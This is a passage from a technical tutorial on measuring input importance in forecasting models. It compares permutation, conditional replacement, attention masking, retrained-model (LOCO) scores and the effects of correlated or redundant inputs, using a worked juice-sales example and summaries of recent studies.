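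To find out why, Hooker and colleagues studied a simpler case in which the target depended on $x_1$ alone and $x_2$ was merely correlated with it. Shuffling either input produces points far from the diagonal band where the data lie. A decision tree can only return an average of nearby training examples, and far from the band its splits may have selected those examples by $x_1$ or by $x_2$, so the forest's output depends on $x_2$ more than it should. Hooker and colleagues also trained 100 neural networks on such data and found that the networks' predictions disagreed with each other much more away from the band. These erratic predictions increase the error after shuffling, which inflates the importance measured by permutation.

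They also compared four alternatives on ten simulated datasets of 200 examples each. One was conditional replacement, and the other three required retraining the model. All four gave the same ranking of the inputs and lowered the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ when the two were correlated. On real hourly bicycle rental records, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling the column.

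Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-input test with 2,000 examples per dataset and calculated reference values. When the correlation parameter rose from 0 to 0.9, the reference value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell from 0.167 to 0.033, but the scores from ordinary permutation stayed near 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network and rose for the random forest.

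The gap between the neural network's result and the reference value of 0.033 seems to come mostly from a difference in how importance is defined, although Borgonovo and colleagues count all of it as extrapolation error. The reference value assumes conditional replacement. Marginal replacement should give 0.167 for a function with a weight of 1 on $x_1$, whatever the correlation, and the network had very nearly learned the true weights, since its error was about as small as the noise allowed. Only the forest's rise above 0.167 is clearly an artefact. The network seems to have extrapolated well, with ten times as much data as in the comparison by Hooker and colleagues and a target that is a plain weighted sum.

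A model can make absurd predictions when the replacement values create an unrealistic combination of inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs to the Boston housing data, a standard test set of 506 records. It was the most accurate of the three models they kept. For a house worth $8,800, which the model valued at $6,000, the property tax rate received a SHAP value of $448,000. That figure was based partly on a prediction of −$1 million for a combination of inputs that no house had. The permutation score for a zoning variable was about 220, but it fell to 0.72 when they kept the shuffled values plausible.

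Their remedy is a form of conditional replacement that takes little computation. It transforms each input to follow a normal distribution, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back to the original scale. In the ten-input test, this brought the neural network's results close to the reference values. The proof that the new points follow the original distribution assumes that the dependence between inputs takes a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. There is little reason to expect this of a holiday flag and a promotion calendar.

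### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional replacement avoids impossible inputs, but it also changes what the score means, and researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend marginal replacement for almost all uses because conditional replacement confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional replacement for risk management, where they object to judging a model on inputs outside the data distribution.

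The strongest objection to conditional replacement is that it can give credit to an input the network does not use. The juice network does not use the season, but learning only that a week is in summer raises the expected forecast from 78 cartons to 112. The season therefore appears to contribute 34 cartons, though only because it is a clue to the temperature. Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two orders in which the inputs can be added. They assign 17 cartons to the season and 33 to the temperature under conditional replacement, compared with 0 and 50 under marginal replacement.

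Leave-one-out scores don't have this problem. If the temperature stays in place, no replacement for the season can change the forecast, so the season scores zero under either scheme. When inputs are removed one at a time, the schemes differ only in the size of the scores, such as 50 or 16 for the temperature. They can give different scores to unused inputs once the analyst removes several inputs at once and credits the differences between the results.

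Chen and colleagues found the effect in American health survey data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index scored zero with marginal replacement, but conditional replacement gave it a share of the credit, mostly taken from the four inputs the model used. They point out that conditional replacement can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive attribute through other inputs that stand in for it.

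Chen and colleagues call marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and support each with an experiment. For a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. That result was close to guaranteed, because a marginal score measures the effect of resetting one input while holding the rest fixed. The experiment in favour of conditional scores is more informative. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and trained a linear model that keeps few inputs. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes. However, marginal scores did about as well once they switched to a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated inputs. Fitting that model took seconds,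 while the conditional scores needed six hours of preparation.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that conditional scores are true to both the model and the data. It splits each score into a direct effect through the model and an indirect effect through related inputs. Reporting the two parts separately is better than reporting only their sum. In the juice example, the season's 17 cartons would all be indirect effect, and a reader who saw only the 17 could wrongly conclude that the network uses the season.

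An engineer checking how a network uses a temperature reading needs the marginal score, as long as the substitute values stay close to the data. The conditional score is for finding out how much the temperature adds to the information already in the calendar inputs.

### Leaving the slot empty

Some networks can run with an input slot left empty. Transformers, the architecture behind most large pretrained forecasters, break their input into pieces called tokens, which may be patches of an image or stretches of a time series. A layer called attention then combines the tokens in a weighted average:

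$$o = \sum_i \alpha_i u_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}},$$

where $u_i$ is the content of token $i$ and $a_i$ measures its relevance. Setting $a_i$ to minus infinity makes the weight exactly zero, so nothing from that token gets through. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, masking the heaviest leaves weights of 0.6 and 0.4. No substitute value is involved, but the network now gives the remaining tokens more weight than before, and whether it handles that well depends on its training.

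In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), Jain, Salman and colleagues proposed dropping tokens to remedy what they called missingness bias, the systematic distortion that substitutes such as black pixels cause in a classifier's output. Older image networks slide filters across the whole picture, so they cannot skip part of it. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples of partly masked images that a transformer still classifies correctly when it discards the masked tokens, but that ResNet-50, an older network, misclassifies.

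*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* ablates an input to its conflict-forecasting network by setting a gate to zero. The gate is a factor $g_j \ge 0$ that multiplies all the values of input $j$. The inputs are standardised, so zero means the average, and by the published formulas this ablation is equivalent to mean replacement. Closing the gate on a drought index, for example, has the same result as leaving it open and setting the index to its average in every month. A country whose drought index is near its average will therefore get a low score for drought, however strongly the network responds to the index.

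Pretrained forecasters come closer to actually omitting an input, because they accept histories of any length and any number of extra inputs. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, used this flexibility to explain forecasts of electricity use in south-west Germany. They removed temperature from Chronos-2 by running it without the temperature series, and removed the oldest readings by shortening the history. They replaced recent readings with a missing-value code, which Chronos-2 converts to a zero plus a marker that distinguishes it from a measured zero. TabPFN-TS, the other network they tested, cannot take gaps in the target, so they deleted the rows for those readings instead. They needed a baseline only when no inputs were left, and used the average load over roughly the previous year.

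A skipping score still depends on how the analyst supplied the input. In *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Kreusel, Beichter and colleagues (2026) gave four pretrained networks the hour, weekday and holiday information in seven formats, and also ran them without it. They measured error on a scale where 1 is roughly the error of repeating the previous week. For Chronos-2 on holidays, the error was 2.23 without the calendar, 2.02 with a separate yes/no column for each hour and weekday, and 1.23 with the best of the formats that replace the calendar with typical past values of the target. Removing the same calendar information raises the error by 0.2 or 1.0, depending on the format. On ordinary days, the yes/no columns made Chronos-2 slightly worse than no calendar, so the calendar would appear harmful in an ablation that used those columns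 but useful in one that used typical past values.

Skipping is safer than substitution only if the removed values do not reach the network by another route, such as a four-week average that includes the missing week, or a scaling factor computed before the removal. The network must also have trained on inputs with similar gaps, and those gaps must have been unrelated to the values they hid. If a weather station tends to fail in storms, for example, a network trained on its records may treat a missing temperature as a sign of a storm. The same conditions apply when researchers withhold observations from AI weather forecasts.

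Training with randomly missing inputs meets the last two conditions. A network trained this way with squared error learns, in the ideal case, to forecast $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_S]$, the expected outcome given whichever inputs $S$ it still has. If the juice network's forecasts with all inputs are accurate, its forecast for a summer week without the temperature would be 112 cartons. Conditional replacement gives the same result, but here no separate model of plausible temperatures is needed. Skipping an input after this kind of training therefore amounts to choosing conditional over marginal replacement.

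In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal trained networks on inputs with most of the tokens removed at random, and found that these networks were much more robust to removal afterwards. SHAPformer, the forecasting network that Hertel, Pütz and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines such training with masked attention. During training, each extra input and each past day has a 50% chance of being hidden. On German electricity data, its typical error was 265.9 megawatts, about 1% higher than the 263.1 of an ordinary transformer, and training took considerably longer.

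On simulated data with known effects, SHAPformer's importance scores were close to the truth, except for the month, where they were too low. Sampling-based scores for the ordinary transformer were further off. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of the truth accounts for dependencies between inputs, which favours the conditional answer. The comparison also used two different networks, so the ordinary transformer may really have relied on different inputs.

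The strongest recent evidence that training matters more than architecture comes from medical classifiers. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured missingness bias, the shift in the frequencies of predicted classes when inputs are removed at random, with 0 meaning no shift. In one of their three image datasets, giving a transformer masked attention reduced the bias only from 0.17 to 0.15. Fine-tuning on images with random gaps brought it below 0.03 in all three. For tables of patient data, they used XGBoost, a decision-tree program with built-in support for missing values. That support increased the bias in two of the three datasets, in one case from 0.10 to 0.21, while training on random gaps reduced it to less than 0.01 in all three. The increase probably occurred because XGBoost sends missing values down a default branch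 at each split, and complete training data give it no basis for choosing that branch.

Sridhar and colleagues also offer a less demanding fix for networks that can't be retrained. They leave the classifier unchanged and fit a linear correction to its outputs, so that predictions on incomplete inputs agree better with those on complete ones. In several tests this removed more bias than retraining did. It corrects the overall tilt towards one class, but individual scores may still be wrong.

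A similar check works for forecasts. If removing an input only takes information away, the average forecast over the whole dataset should stay the same. The juice network's ordinary forecasts average 78 cartons. Setting the temperature to zero lowers the average to 60, and setting it to the training mean lowers it to 72. Random draws give 78 for this network but 73 for the one with the extra summer term, a sign that combinations of inputs that never occurred are distorting the second network's average. Conditional replacement gives 78 for both networks.

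## Retraining the network without an input

If the grocery chain stopped paying for weather data, it would probably train a new juice network without the temperature rather than feed the existing one a substitute temperature every week. LOCO, short for "leave out covariates", measures how much worse the new network's forecasts would be than the existing one's.

Let $\mu(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ be the best possible forecast of the target $Y$ from all the inputs, and $\mu_{-j}$ the best possible forecast without input $j$. The LOCO score is the rise in expected squared error:

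$$\psi_j = \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big].$$

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, note that this score equals $\mathbb{E}[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X))^2]$, the average squared gap between the two forecasts. Random variation that no input can predict adds equally to both errors, so it cancels. The score can't be negative, and dividing it by the variance of $Y$ gives the fall in $R^2$, the share of the variance that a model explains.

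### Compensation

Suppose juice sales exactly follow the formula that the first juice network learned. That network, which ignores the season, forecasts 60 cartons in winter, 70 in spring and autumn, and 96 or 128 in summer, depending on the temperature. If the analyst sets the temperature to its mean of 12 °C, it forecasts 72 cartons every week, and its mean squared error rises from zero to 502.

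A network trained without the temperature would use the season instead. It would forecast 60 cartons in winter, 70 in spring and autumn, and 112 in summer. Only the summer forecasts would be wrong, by 16 cartons each, so the mean squared error would be 64.

The chain should expect the larger loss if the weather feed breaks and the software fills the gap with the mean, and the smaller one if it cancels the subscription and retrains the network. LOCO measures only the information that the other inputs don't supply, so temperature scores lower the more closely they track it.

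The trained network $f$ does not appear in the definition of LOCO, so the score can't show what that network relies on. For example, when Ghoroghchian and colleagues gave Chronos-2 the future values of a random walk, it hardly used them, but the LOCO score of that input would be very high. Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, found that mean replacement in a fixed network overestimates importance when inputs are correlated. The higher score is an overestimate if the aim is to estimate LOCO, but it can still describe the fixed network accurately.

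Retraining also avoids most of the problems with baselines. Analysts often keep the architecture and hold the unwanted input at a constant, such as its mean, throughout training. Because every training example contains that constant, it is not off-distribution for the new network, and the choice of constant matters little.

### Estimating the score

Nobody knows the best possible forecasts, so the analyst estimates LOCO with two trained networks:

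1. Divide the data by date and train a network on the earlier part with all the inputs.
2. Train another network on the same dates, with the same settings, but without input $j$.
3. Run both on the later part and record the difference in squared error at each time step, $d_t = (y_t - f_{-j,t})^2 - (y_t - f_t)^2$.
4. Average the differences to get the score $\bar d$.
5. Repeat with other random seeds and, if there are enough data, other test periods.

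If the differences over $n$ test steps have a standard deviation of $s$, the usual 95% interval is $\bar d \pm 1.96\, s/\sqrt{n}$. In the juice example, the difference is 256 in summer weeks and zero in other weeks, so two years of test weeks give a score of 64 with an interval from about 43 to 85. This interval is too narrow when forecast errors persist from one week to the next, as they tend to, because the formula assumes that the weeks are independent. Resampling blocks of consecutive weeks is safer.

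The interval also fails when the true score is zero, because the two networks then approach the same forecasts and the differences between them no longer follow the usual statistical theory. Sun and Raskutti checked this on 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 examples each. Their neural networks' intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time when it was above zero, but much less often when it was zero. This makes the interval unreliable for identifying useless inputs. Sun and Raskutti recommend using separate data for the full and reduced models in such cases.

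The test data must come later than the training data because a forecaster never has data from after the week being forecast. If the analyst picks test weeks at random, a hot week in July may have training weeks just before and just after it. A network without the temperature could learn from those weeks that July was hot that year, and the temperature would look less useful than it will be next summer. Overlapping windows make this worse. When a network forecasts 96 hours at a time, two windows that start an hour apart share 95 of those hours, so a random split would put nearly identical examples in both the training and test data. Averages used for scaling should also come only from the training period.

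Random seeds matter more for LOCO than for fixed-model ablation. Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations*, show that

$$\text{estimated score} - \text{true score} = \mathcal{E}_{-j} - \mathcal{E} + \text{sampling noise},$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the full network's excess error, meaning its error beyond that of the best possible forecast, and $\mathcal{E}_{-j}$ is the same for the network without input $j$. If the excess errors are 10 and 30, a true score of 64 comes out at 84. If they are the other way round, an input with a true score of 5 comes out at −15. In permutation tests the same network makes both sets of forecasts, so most of this error cancels.

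Paillard and colleagues found that when a network is retrained with several seeds, it is better to average the forecasts and compute one score from them than to average the scores. Averaging the forecasts reduces the excess errors. When those errors come from random variation in training, averaging $B$ networks whose outputs have a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the error in the score by $\rho + (1-\rho)/B$. Ten networks with a correlation of 0.5 would leave 55% of it. In tests on three simulated problems with 512 examples each, averaging forecasts gave more accurate LOCO scores and separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better than averaging scores did.

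### Two studies that chose differently

*Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals* (Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik, 2026) tests which aspects of central-bank news help to forecast the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars. The study used two years of hourly rates and 927 articles, and a language model labelled the policy stance of each article. The forecasting models were ensembles of decision trees, not neural networks. The researchers removed inputs one after another in a predefined order, retrained the models after each removal, and recorded the change in $R^2$ from the previous step. They always tested on data later than the training data. They computed an interval for each change by resampling, and corrected for the number of inputs tested.

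Eleven inputs passed both checks. A flag marking hours with monetary-policy news had the highest score, 0.012. Six inputs had negative scores, including the total number of articles in the past 24 hours, whose removal raised $R^2$ by 0.010. Since a true LOCO score is never negative, the models' forecasts must have been some way from the best possible.

For forecasts one hour ahead, the best model had an $R^2$ of 0.915, well below the 0.9988 from simply repeating the current exchange rate. Kodeih and colleagues report this and argue that it does not rule out attribution within the fitted models, but it does limit what the scores can mean. Averaged over the four horizons they tested, repeating the current rate leaves only 0.9% of the variance unexplained, so no input could add more than 0.009 to the $R^2$ of a model that made good use of the current rate. The news flag's score of 0.012 therefore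 can't purely reflect new information about the exchange rate. Some of it probably reflects how well the tree models coped with a particular set of inputs. Kodeih and colleagues also used a single random seed, so their intervals cover variation between test periods but not randomness in training.

Jiang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *ConceptTS*, chose not to retrain their network, which forecasts fine-particle pollution in Beijing for the next 96 hours. The network passes its information through named concepts such as "cold" and "calm", each with an activation between 0 and 1. One group of concepts describes the past 96 hours, another the forecast period as a whole, and another the short blocks within that period. To remove a group, the researchers fixed each of its concepts at its mean activation, so they ablated internal parts of the network rather than its raw inputs.

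| Concepts removed | Mean absolute error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.0 |
| Past 96 hours | 15.1 |
| Forecast period as a whole | 16.5 |
| Short blocks | 58.2 |

They did not retrain the network because one trained without a group could compensate by getting the same information from the other groups, which would hide how much the original network depended on the missing group.

Other results in *ConceptTS* suggest how much difference retraining would have made. Jiang and colleagues trained one version of the network with the forecast period divided into only two long blocks, and its error was 25.1. Another version, trained with no information about conditions in the forecast period, had an error of 55.6. A network retrained without the short blocks, but with the concepts for the whole period, would probably have an error between these two. The fixed network had a higher error than both,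 at 58.2, because it could not adjust to the missing blocks.

Retraining suits the purpose of Kodeih and colleagues, who want to know which news signals are worth including in a forecasting system, because a signal adds little if other inputs can replace it. Jiang and colleagues were right not to retrain, since they want to know what a finished network depends on and retraining would have given them a different network to explain.

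### Why the order of removal matters

Kodeih and colleagues did not put each input back before removing the next. Each score therefore depends on which inputs they had already removed, as the juice example shows. Without the temperature or the season, the best forecast is the average of 78 cartons every week, and the mean squared error is 466.

| Removed first | Score for temperature | Score for season | Total |
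|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 64 | 402 | 466 |
| Season | 466 | 0 | 466 |

The season is worth nothing while the temperature is present, and 402 once it has gone. Verdinelli and Wasserman define LOCO for any subset $M$ of the inputs as

$$\psi(j, M) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_M] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_{M \setminus \{j\}}]\big)^2\Big].$$

Each step of a cumulative removal estimates this quantity for a smaller $M$, so scores from different steps are not directly comparable. Fixing the removal order in advance stops researchers from choosing an order that favours their preferred result, but the scores still depend on the order.

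The exchange-rate results show signs of this. The flag for hours with news scored 0.012 in the cumulative sequence, but removing the news-timing inputs together from the full set lowered $R^2$ by only 0.0005. One likely reason is that other inputs carrying similar information had been removed before the flag. Putting each input back before removing the next would have required no more retraining and given all the scores the same baseline.

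### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

LOCO requires training one extra network for every input, while fixed-model ablation requires no extra training. For the 14-variable version of the M5 sales data, LOCO would require 15 trained networks, or 150 with ten seeds, and each additional training period would require as many again.

The simplest way to shorten retraining is a warm start. Sun and Raskutti start with the weights of the full network, hold the unwanted input at its mean, and continue training. They stop when the error on a separate validation set has not improved for several passes through the data. In the juice example, the mean squared error would start at 502, the fixed model's error, and fall towards 64 as the network learned to use the season. If training stops too soon, the score will be somewhere between the two, and will measure neither how much the fixed model relies on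 the input nor how well a retrained network can do without it.

On simulated data with 100 inputs and 5,000 examples, the warm start was faster than full retraining and matched its results more closely than fixed-model ablation did. When Sun and Raskutti used the warm start to estimate Shapley values, which need many more retrained models, it was two to three times as fast as retraining. Their proof that the method approaches the right answer assumes a very wide network.

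Lazy training replaces the extra training with a calculation. *Lazy* here means that the weights hardly move. If $\theta$ stands for the full network's weights and $\Delta$ for a small correction to them, then

$$f_{\theta + \Delta}(x) \approx f_\theta(x) + \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x)^\top \Delta.$$

Because the right-hand side is linear in $\Delta$, the method in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks* (2022) can train the network once, then find the correction for each missing input by solving a system of linear equations, with a penalty that keeps the correction small. Sun and Raskutti found it about as accurate as their warm start but much slower with 5,000 examples, because choosing the strength of the penalty requires many fits.

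*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (Singh, Pennella and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to yes/no outcomes, such as whether a product will sell out, and reports that it needs less computation than retraining. The theory requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than the square root of the number of examples. The network in the paper's simulations had about 3,000 weights and 5,000 examples, and the square root of 5,000 is only about 71, so the theory offers little assurance about networks of ordinary size. The significance test also assumes that the score of a useless input follows a normal distribution, but Sun and Raskutti found that the usual interval fails for such inputs.

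In-context models need no retraining. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) explains that TabPFN, a transformer for tables of data, receives the training examples as part of its input and predicts new rows without changing its weights. To leave out an input, the analyst deletes its column and runs the model again. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, point out that this makes LOCO practical even with large transformers. The weights stay fixed, as in fixed-model ablation, but the model infers again how the remaining columns relate to the target, so it can compensate much as a retrained network would. Paillard and colleagues repeated their comparison using TabICL, another model for tables, and again got more accurate scores by averaging forecasts first.

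A dataset may be too large for an in-context model. According to *TabPFN* (2025), a review for statisticians, the developers of the 2025 version claimed superior accuracy on datasets of up to 10,000 samples, but the exchange-rate study had 17,517 hourly observations. An in-context model may also miss a relationship that a network trained on the same data would have learned, as Chronos-2 did with the future values of the random walk. The LOCO score for that input would then be far too low.

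## Correlated and redundant inputs

The season's LOCO score depends heavily on whether the temperature is present because the two inputs carry much of the same information. Such overlap distorts ablation scores in different ways depending on whether the analyst retrains the network.

### How correlation shrinks a LOCO score

For a linear target, the effect has an exact formula. Suppose that

$$Y = \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2 + \dots + \beta_d X_d + \varepsilon,$$

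where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The best forecast from all the inputs is the weighted sum. Without $X_1$, the best forecast uses $\nu = \mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_{-1}]$ in its place, which is the value of $X_1$ to expect given the other inputs. The two forecasts share all their other terms, so they differ by $\beta_1(X_1 - \nu)$. LOCO is the average squared difference:

$$\psi_1 = \beta_1^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[(X_1 - \nu)^2\big].$$

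The first factor is the strength of the input's effect, and the second is the variance of $X_1$ that the other inputs leave unexplained. For two normally distributed inputs with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, $\nu = \rho X_2$ and the unexplained variance is $1 - \rho^2$. With $\beta_1 = 1$, the score is 1.00 when $\rho = 0$, 0.36 when $\rho = 0.8$ and 0.04 when $\rho = 0.98$.

Suppose a chain nearly always advertises juice in the weeks when it cuts the price, so that advertising and price cuts have a correlation of 0.98. Advertising then gets 4% of the score it would get if the chain advertised at random, although each advert sells just as much juice. The low score is correct as a measure of how much the chain's forecasts need its advertising records. But Verdinelli and Wasserman worry that users will conclude that sales don't depend on advertising, a problem they call correlation distortion.

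A low score is also ambiguous. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study, distinguishes redundant inputs from proxies. Two redundant inputs both affect the target, through their average. A proxy doesn't affect the target but is correlated with an input that does. If the target is the average of two inputs with a correlation of 0.98, each has a LOCO score of 0.01, while a proxy's score is exactly zero. Confidence intervals for LOCO are least reliable near zero, so an analyst would struggle to tell the two cases apart.

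Conditional replacement has the same weakness. In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) prove that, under squared error, replacing an input to the best possible forecast with random values plausible given the other inputs raises the error by exactly twice the LOCO score. In the juice example, shuffling temperatures within each season gave 128, twice the LOCO score of 64.

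### Identical inputs in a trained network

Fixed-model ablation scores do not shrink in this way. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) shows that permuting an input to a linear regression raises the squared error by $2\beta_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_i)$, however strongly the input is correlated with others. In this analysis, permutation scores follow the regression coefficients, while LOCO scores follow the t-statistics, which divide each coefficient by its standard error.

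Bladen and colleagues assume in their derivation that the fitted coefficients equal the true ones. They consider this harmless because errors in the coefficients raise the model's error both before and after the permutation. But the permutation score contains the square of the fitted coefficient, which is hard to estimate when inputs are strongly correlated. With two inputs, the coefficient's standard error is five times as large at a correlation of 0.98 as at zero.

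With identical inputs, the data do not determine the coefficients at all. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both exact copies of the target, with mean 0 and variance 1. Every network of the form

$$f = w x_1 + (1 - w) x_2$$

then forecasts perfectly, whatever the value of $w$. If the analyst replaces $x_1$ with its mean, the forecast misses by $w$ times the target, so the mean squared error rises from zero to $w^2$. Replacing $x_2$ instead raises it to $(1-w)^2$.

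| $w$ | Error without $x_1$ | Error without $x_2$ | Sum | Error without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 1 |

These three networks give the same forecast for every possible record because the two inputs never differ. The two ablation scores sum to half the joint loss for one network and 13 times the joint loss for another. LOCO scores both inputs zero for all three networks because a retrained network can always use the other copy.

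In a linear model trained by gradient descent, $w$ depends on the random starting weights. The two inputs are the same, so both weights receive the same update at every step and the gap between them never changes. For example, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end up as 0.7 and 0.3. A weight of 3 would need an unusually wide initial gap. Large weights of opposite sign can arise, however, when two inputs are nearly identical and the model fits noise in the small difference between them. A penalty on large weights pushes $w$ towards 1/2.

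Near-copies are common in forecasting, because a window of past data contains many similar values. If a network spreads its weight evenly over ten near-identical daily temperatures, each scores about 0.01 and the ten scores sum to 0.1, but removing all ten together would score 1. Averaging the forecasts of many networks brings the average weights close to equal. This makes the scores more repeatable, but they still sum to too little because the weight is spread evenly.

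### Redundancy without correlation

Two inputs can also be redundant because of the function the network has learned, even if they are uncorrelated in the data. Suppose $a$ is 1 when the chain advertises juice in the newspaper, $b$ is 1 when it puts up a display at the entrance, and the network has learned

$$\text{demand} = 100 + 30\min(1,\; a + b).$$

An advert or a display adds 30 cartons, and using both adds no more than using one. In a week with both, the forecast is 130. It stays at 130 if the analyst removes only the advert or only the display, so each scores zero, but it falls to 100 if the analyst removes both.

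If the chain made each decision by tossing a coin, the two flags would be independent, yet each would still score zero in any week with both a display and an advert. But their LOCO scores over the whole dataset would be above zero. A forecaster who knows about the display but not the advert is uncertain only in the half of weeks with no display. In those weeks demand is equally likely to be 100 or 130, so its variance is 225. The advert and the display therefore each have a LOCO score of half of 225, or 112.5. The joint score is 168.75.

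In the reverse case, a network has learned $f = x_1 + x_2$ from two inputs with a correlation of 0.98. The function has no redundancy despite this correlation, because removing either input changes the forecast by that input's full value. An analyst can measure correlation from the data alone, but has to remove both inputs from the network together to find out whether one can substitute for the other in the function.

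### Different networks from the same data

Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, tested how strongly correlation between inputs affects attributions. They generated artificial maps of sea-surface temperature with 460 ocean cells, based on the correlations in real records, and strengthened those correlations in steps to create nine levels. The target was a sum of 460 curves, each depending on one cell, so they knew every cell's true contribution. For each level of correlation and each of four training-set sizes, from 1,000 to 1,000,000 maps, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for a total of 360 networks. They then computed attributions with SHAP and by multiplying each input by its gradient, and measured how well these matched the true contributions.

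With stronger correlation, the match between attributions and the truth varied more but was no worse on average. At the higher levels of correlation, some attributions matched the truth closely and others poorly, even when the networks were about equally accurate. With 1,000 training maps, the average match improved at first as correlation increased, which Krell and colleagues suspect is because the smoother maps were easier to learn from.

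Krell and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods described the networks fairly well, and that the networks had learned different patterns. The best evidence is that with 1,000,000 training maps, nearly all the attributions matched the truth, even at the strongest correlation. The methods and correlations had not changed, so the improvement came from the networks. Krell and colleagues also point out that SHAP scores for blocks of cells were almost equal to the sums of the scores for single cells. That is weaker evidence, because the two would match for any network that adds up the effects of its cells, as the true function does.

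They did not test ablation itself, but the findings probably apply to it, because removing single cells gave almost the same results as multiplying inputs by gradients in earlier work with this kind of benchmark. The findings are less certain to apply to functions with interactions, which the benchmark did not include.

In the experiment, the more closely the attributions from different networks agreed with each other, the closer they were to the truth. An analyst who doesn't know the truth can therefore train several networks with different seeds and compare their scores. Strong disagreement is a good reason to distrust any one network's scores as a description of the real process, though each set may still describe its own network correctly. Agreement is less conclusive, since a penalty on large weights could lead every network to split its weight equally between two copies of an input,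 and all of them would then understate the importance of both. Krell and colleagues also found that merging cells into two-by-two blocks made the attributions match the truth much better, because the networks differed mainly in which of several neighbouring cells they used.

Correlation can even lead a model to rely mainly on inputs that have no effect on the target. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated a target equal to $X_1 + X_2$ plus noise, with three further inputs that did not affect it. $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.8. A random forest's built-in importance scores ranked all three irrelevant inputs above $X_1$ and $X_2$. This is because each irrelevant input has a correlation of 0.92 with the sum $X_1 + X_2$, compared with 0.87 for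 $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, so a tree that picks one input at a time tends to pick an irrelevant one first.

Their remedy is to give the training examples different weights, so that the input under study is no longer correlated with the others in the weighted data. This improved the importance scores of both random forests and neural networks in their simulations. However, a few examples can end up with most of the weight. A setting limits how far this can go, and Fröhlich and colleagues found that stronger decorrelation identified the real inputs better but made the forecasts less accurate. The method also requires a specially trained model, so it can't explain a network already in use.

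### Removing correlated inputs together

Joint ablation is the simplest remedy. It gives the identical copies a score of 1 whatever the value of $w$, and gives the advert and the display a score of 30. It also reduces off-distribution inputs. Setting only one of two identical inputs to its mean gives the network a combination that never occurs, but setting both to the mean keeps them equal.

Joint removal also works for LOCO. If two inputs each have a weight of 1 and their correlation is 0.98, each has a LOCO score of 0.04, while their joint score is $2 + 2\rho = 3.96$. *LUCID* (2026), a method based on conditional replacement, gives the example of temperature and season, which can each score low alone even when they matter a great deal together. Its group version replaces both at once.

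*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports permutation scores for a model that classifies objects in the night sky. Three inputs describing an object's shape and size scored 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005 when permuted separately, a total of 0.0007, and 0.0021 when permuted together. In a second model, trained without the most informative input, their joint score was 0.1422. Yet including the three in training did not measurably improve accuracy once the model had the objects' colours. The second model relied heavily on inputs it could have done without, so a joint score from a trained model can still differ greatly from joint LOCO.

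Joint ablation does not divide the credit among the inputs in a group. A score of 30 for the advert and the display together does not show that the chain could drop either one without loss. The analyst also needs the two single scores of zero to show that. The result also depends on which inputs the analyst groups together.

*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes a way to score the members of a group separately. The method removes an input together with everything correlated with it, then adds that input back alone and measures the gain in accuracy. In the juice example, using squared error, this would give the temperature 466 and the season 402. Neither input can mask the other's importance, but the scores sum to 868 when there is only 466 to explain. The season also gets a high score only because it indicates the temperature.

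### iLOCO

Instead of choosing between single and joint scores, an analyst can compare them. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, define

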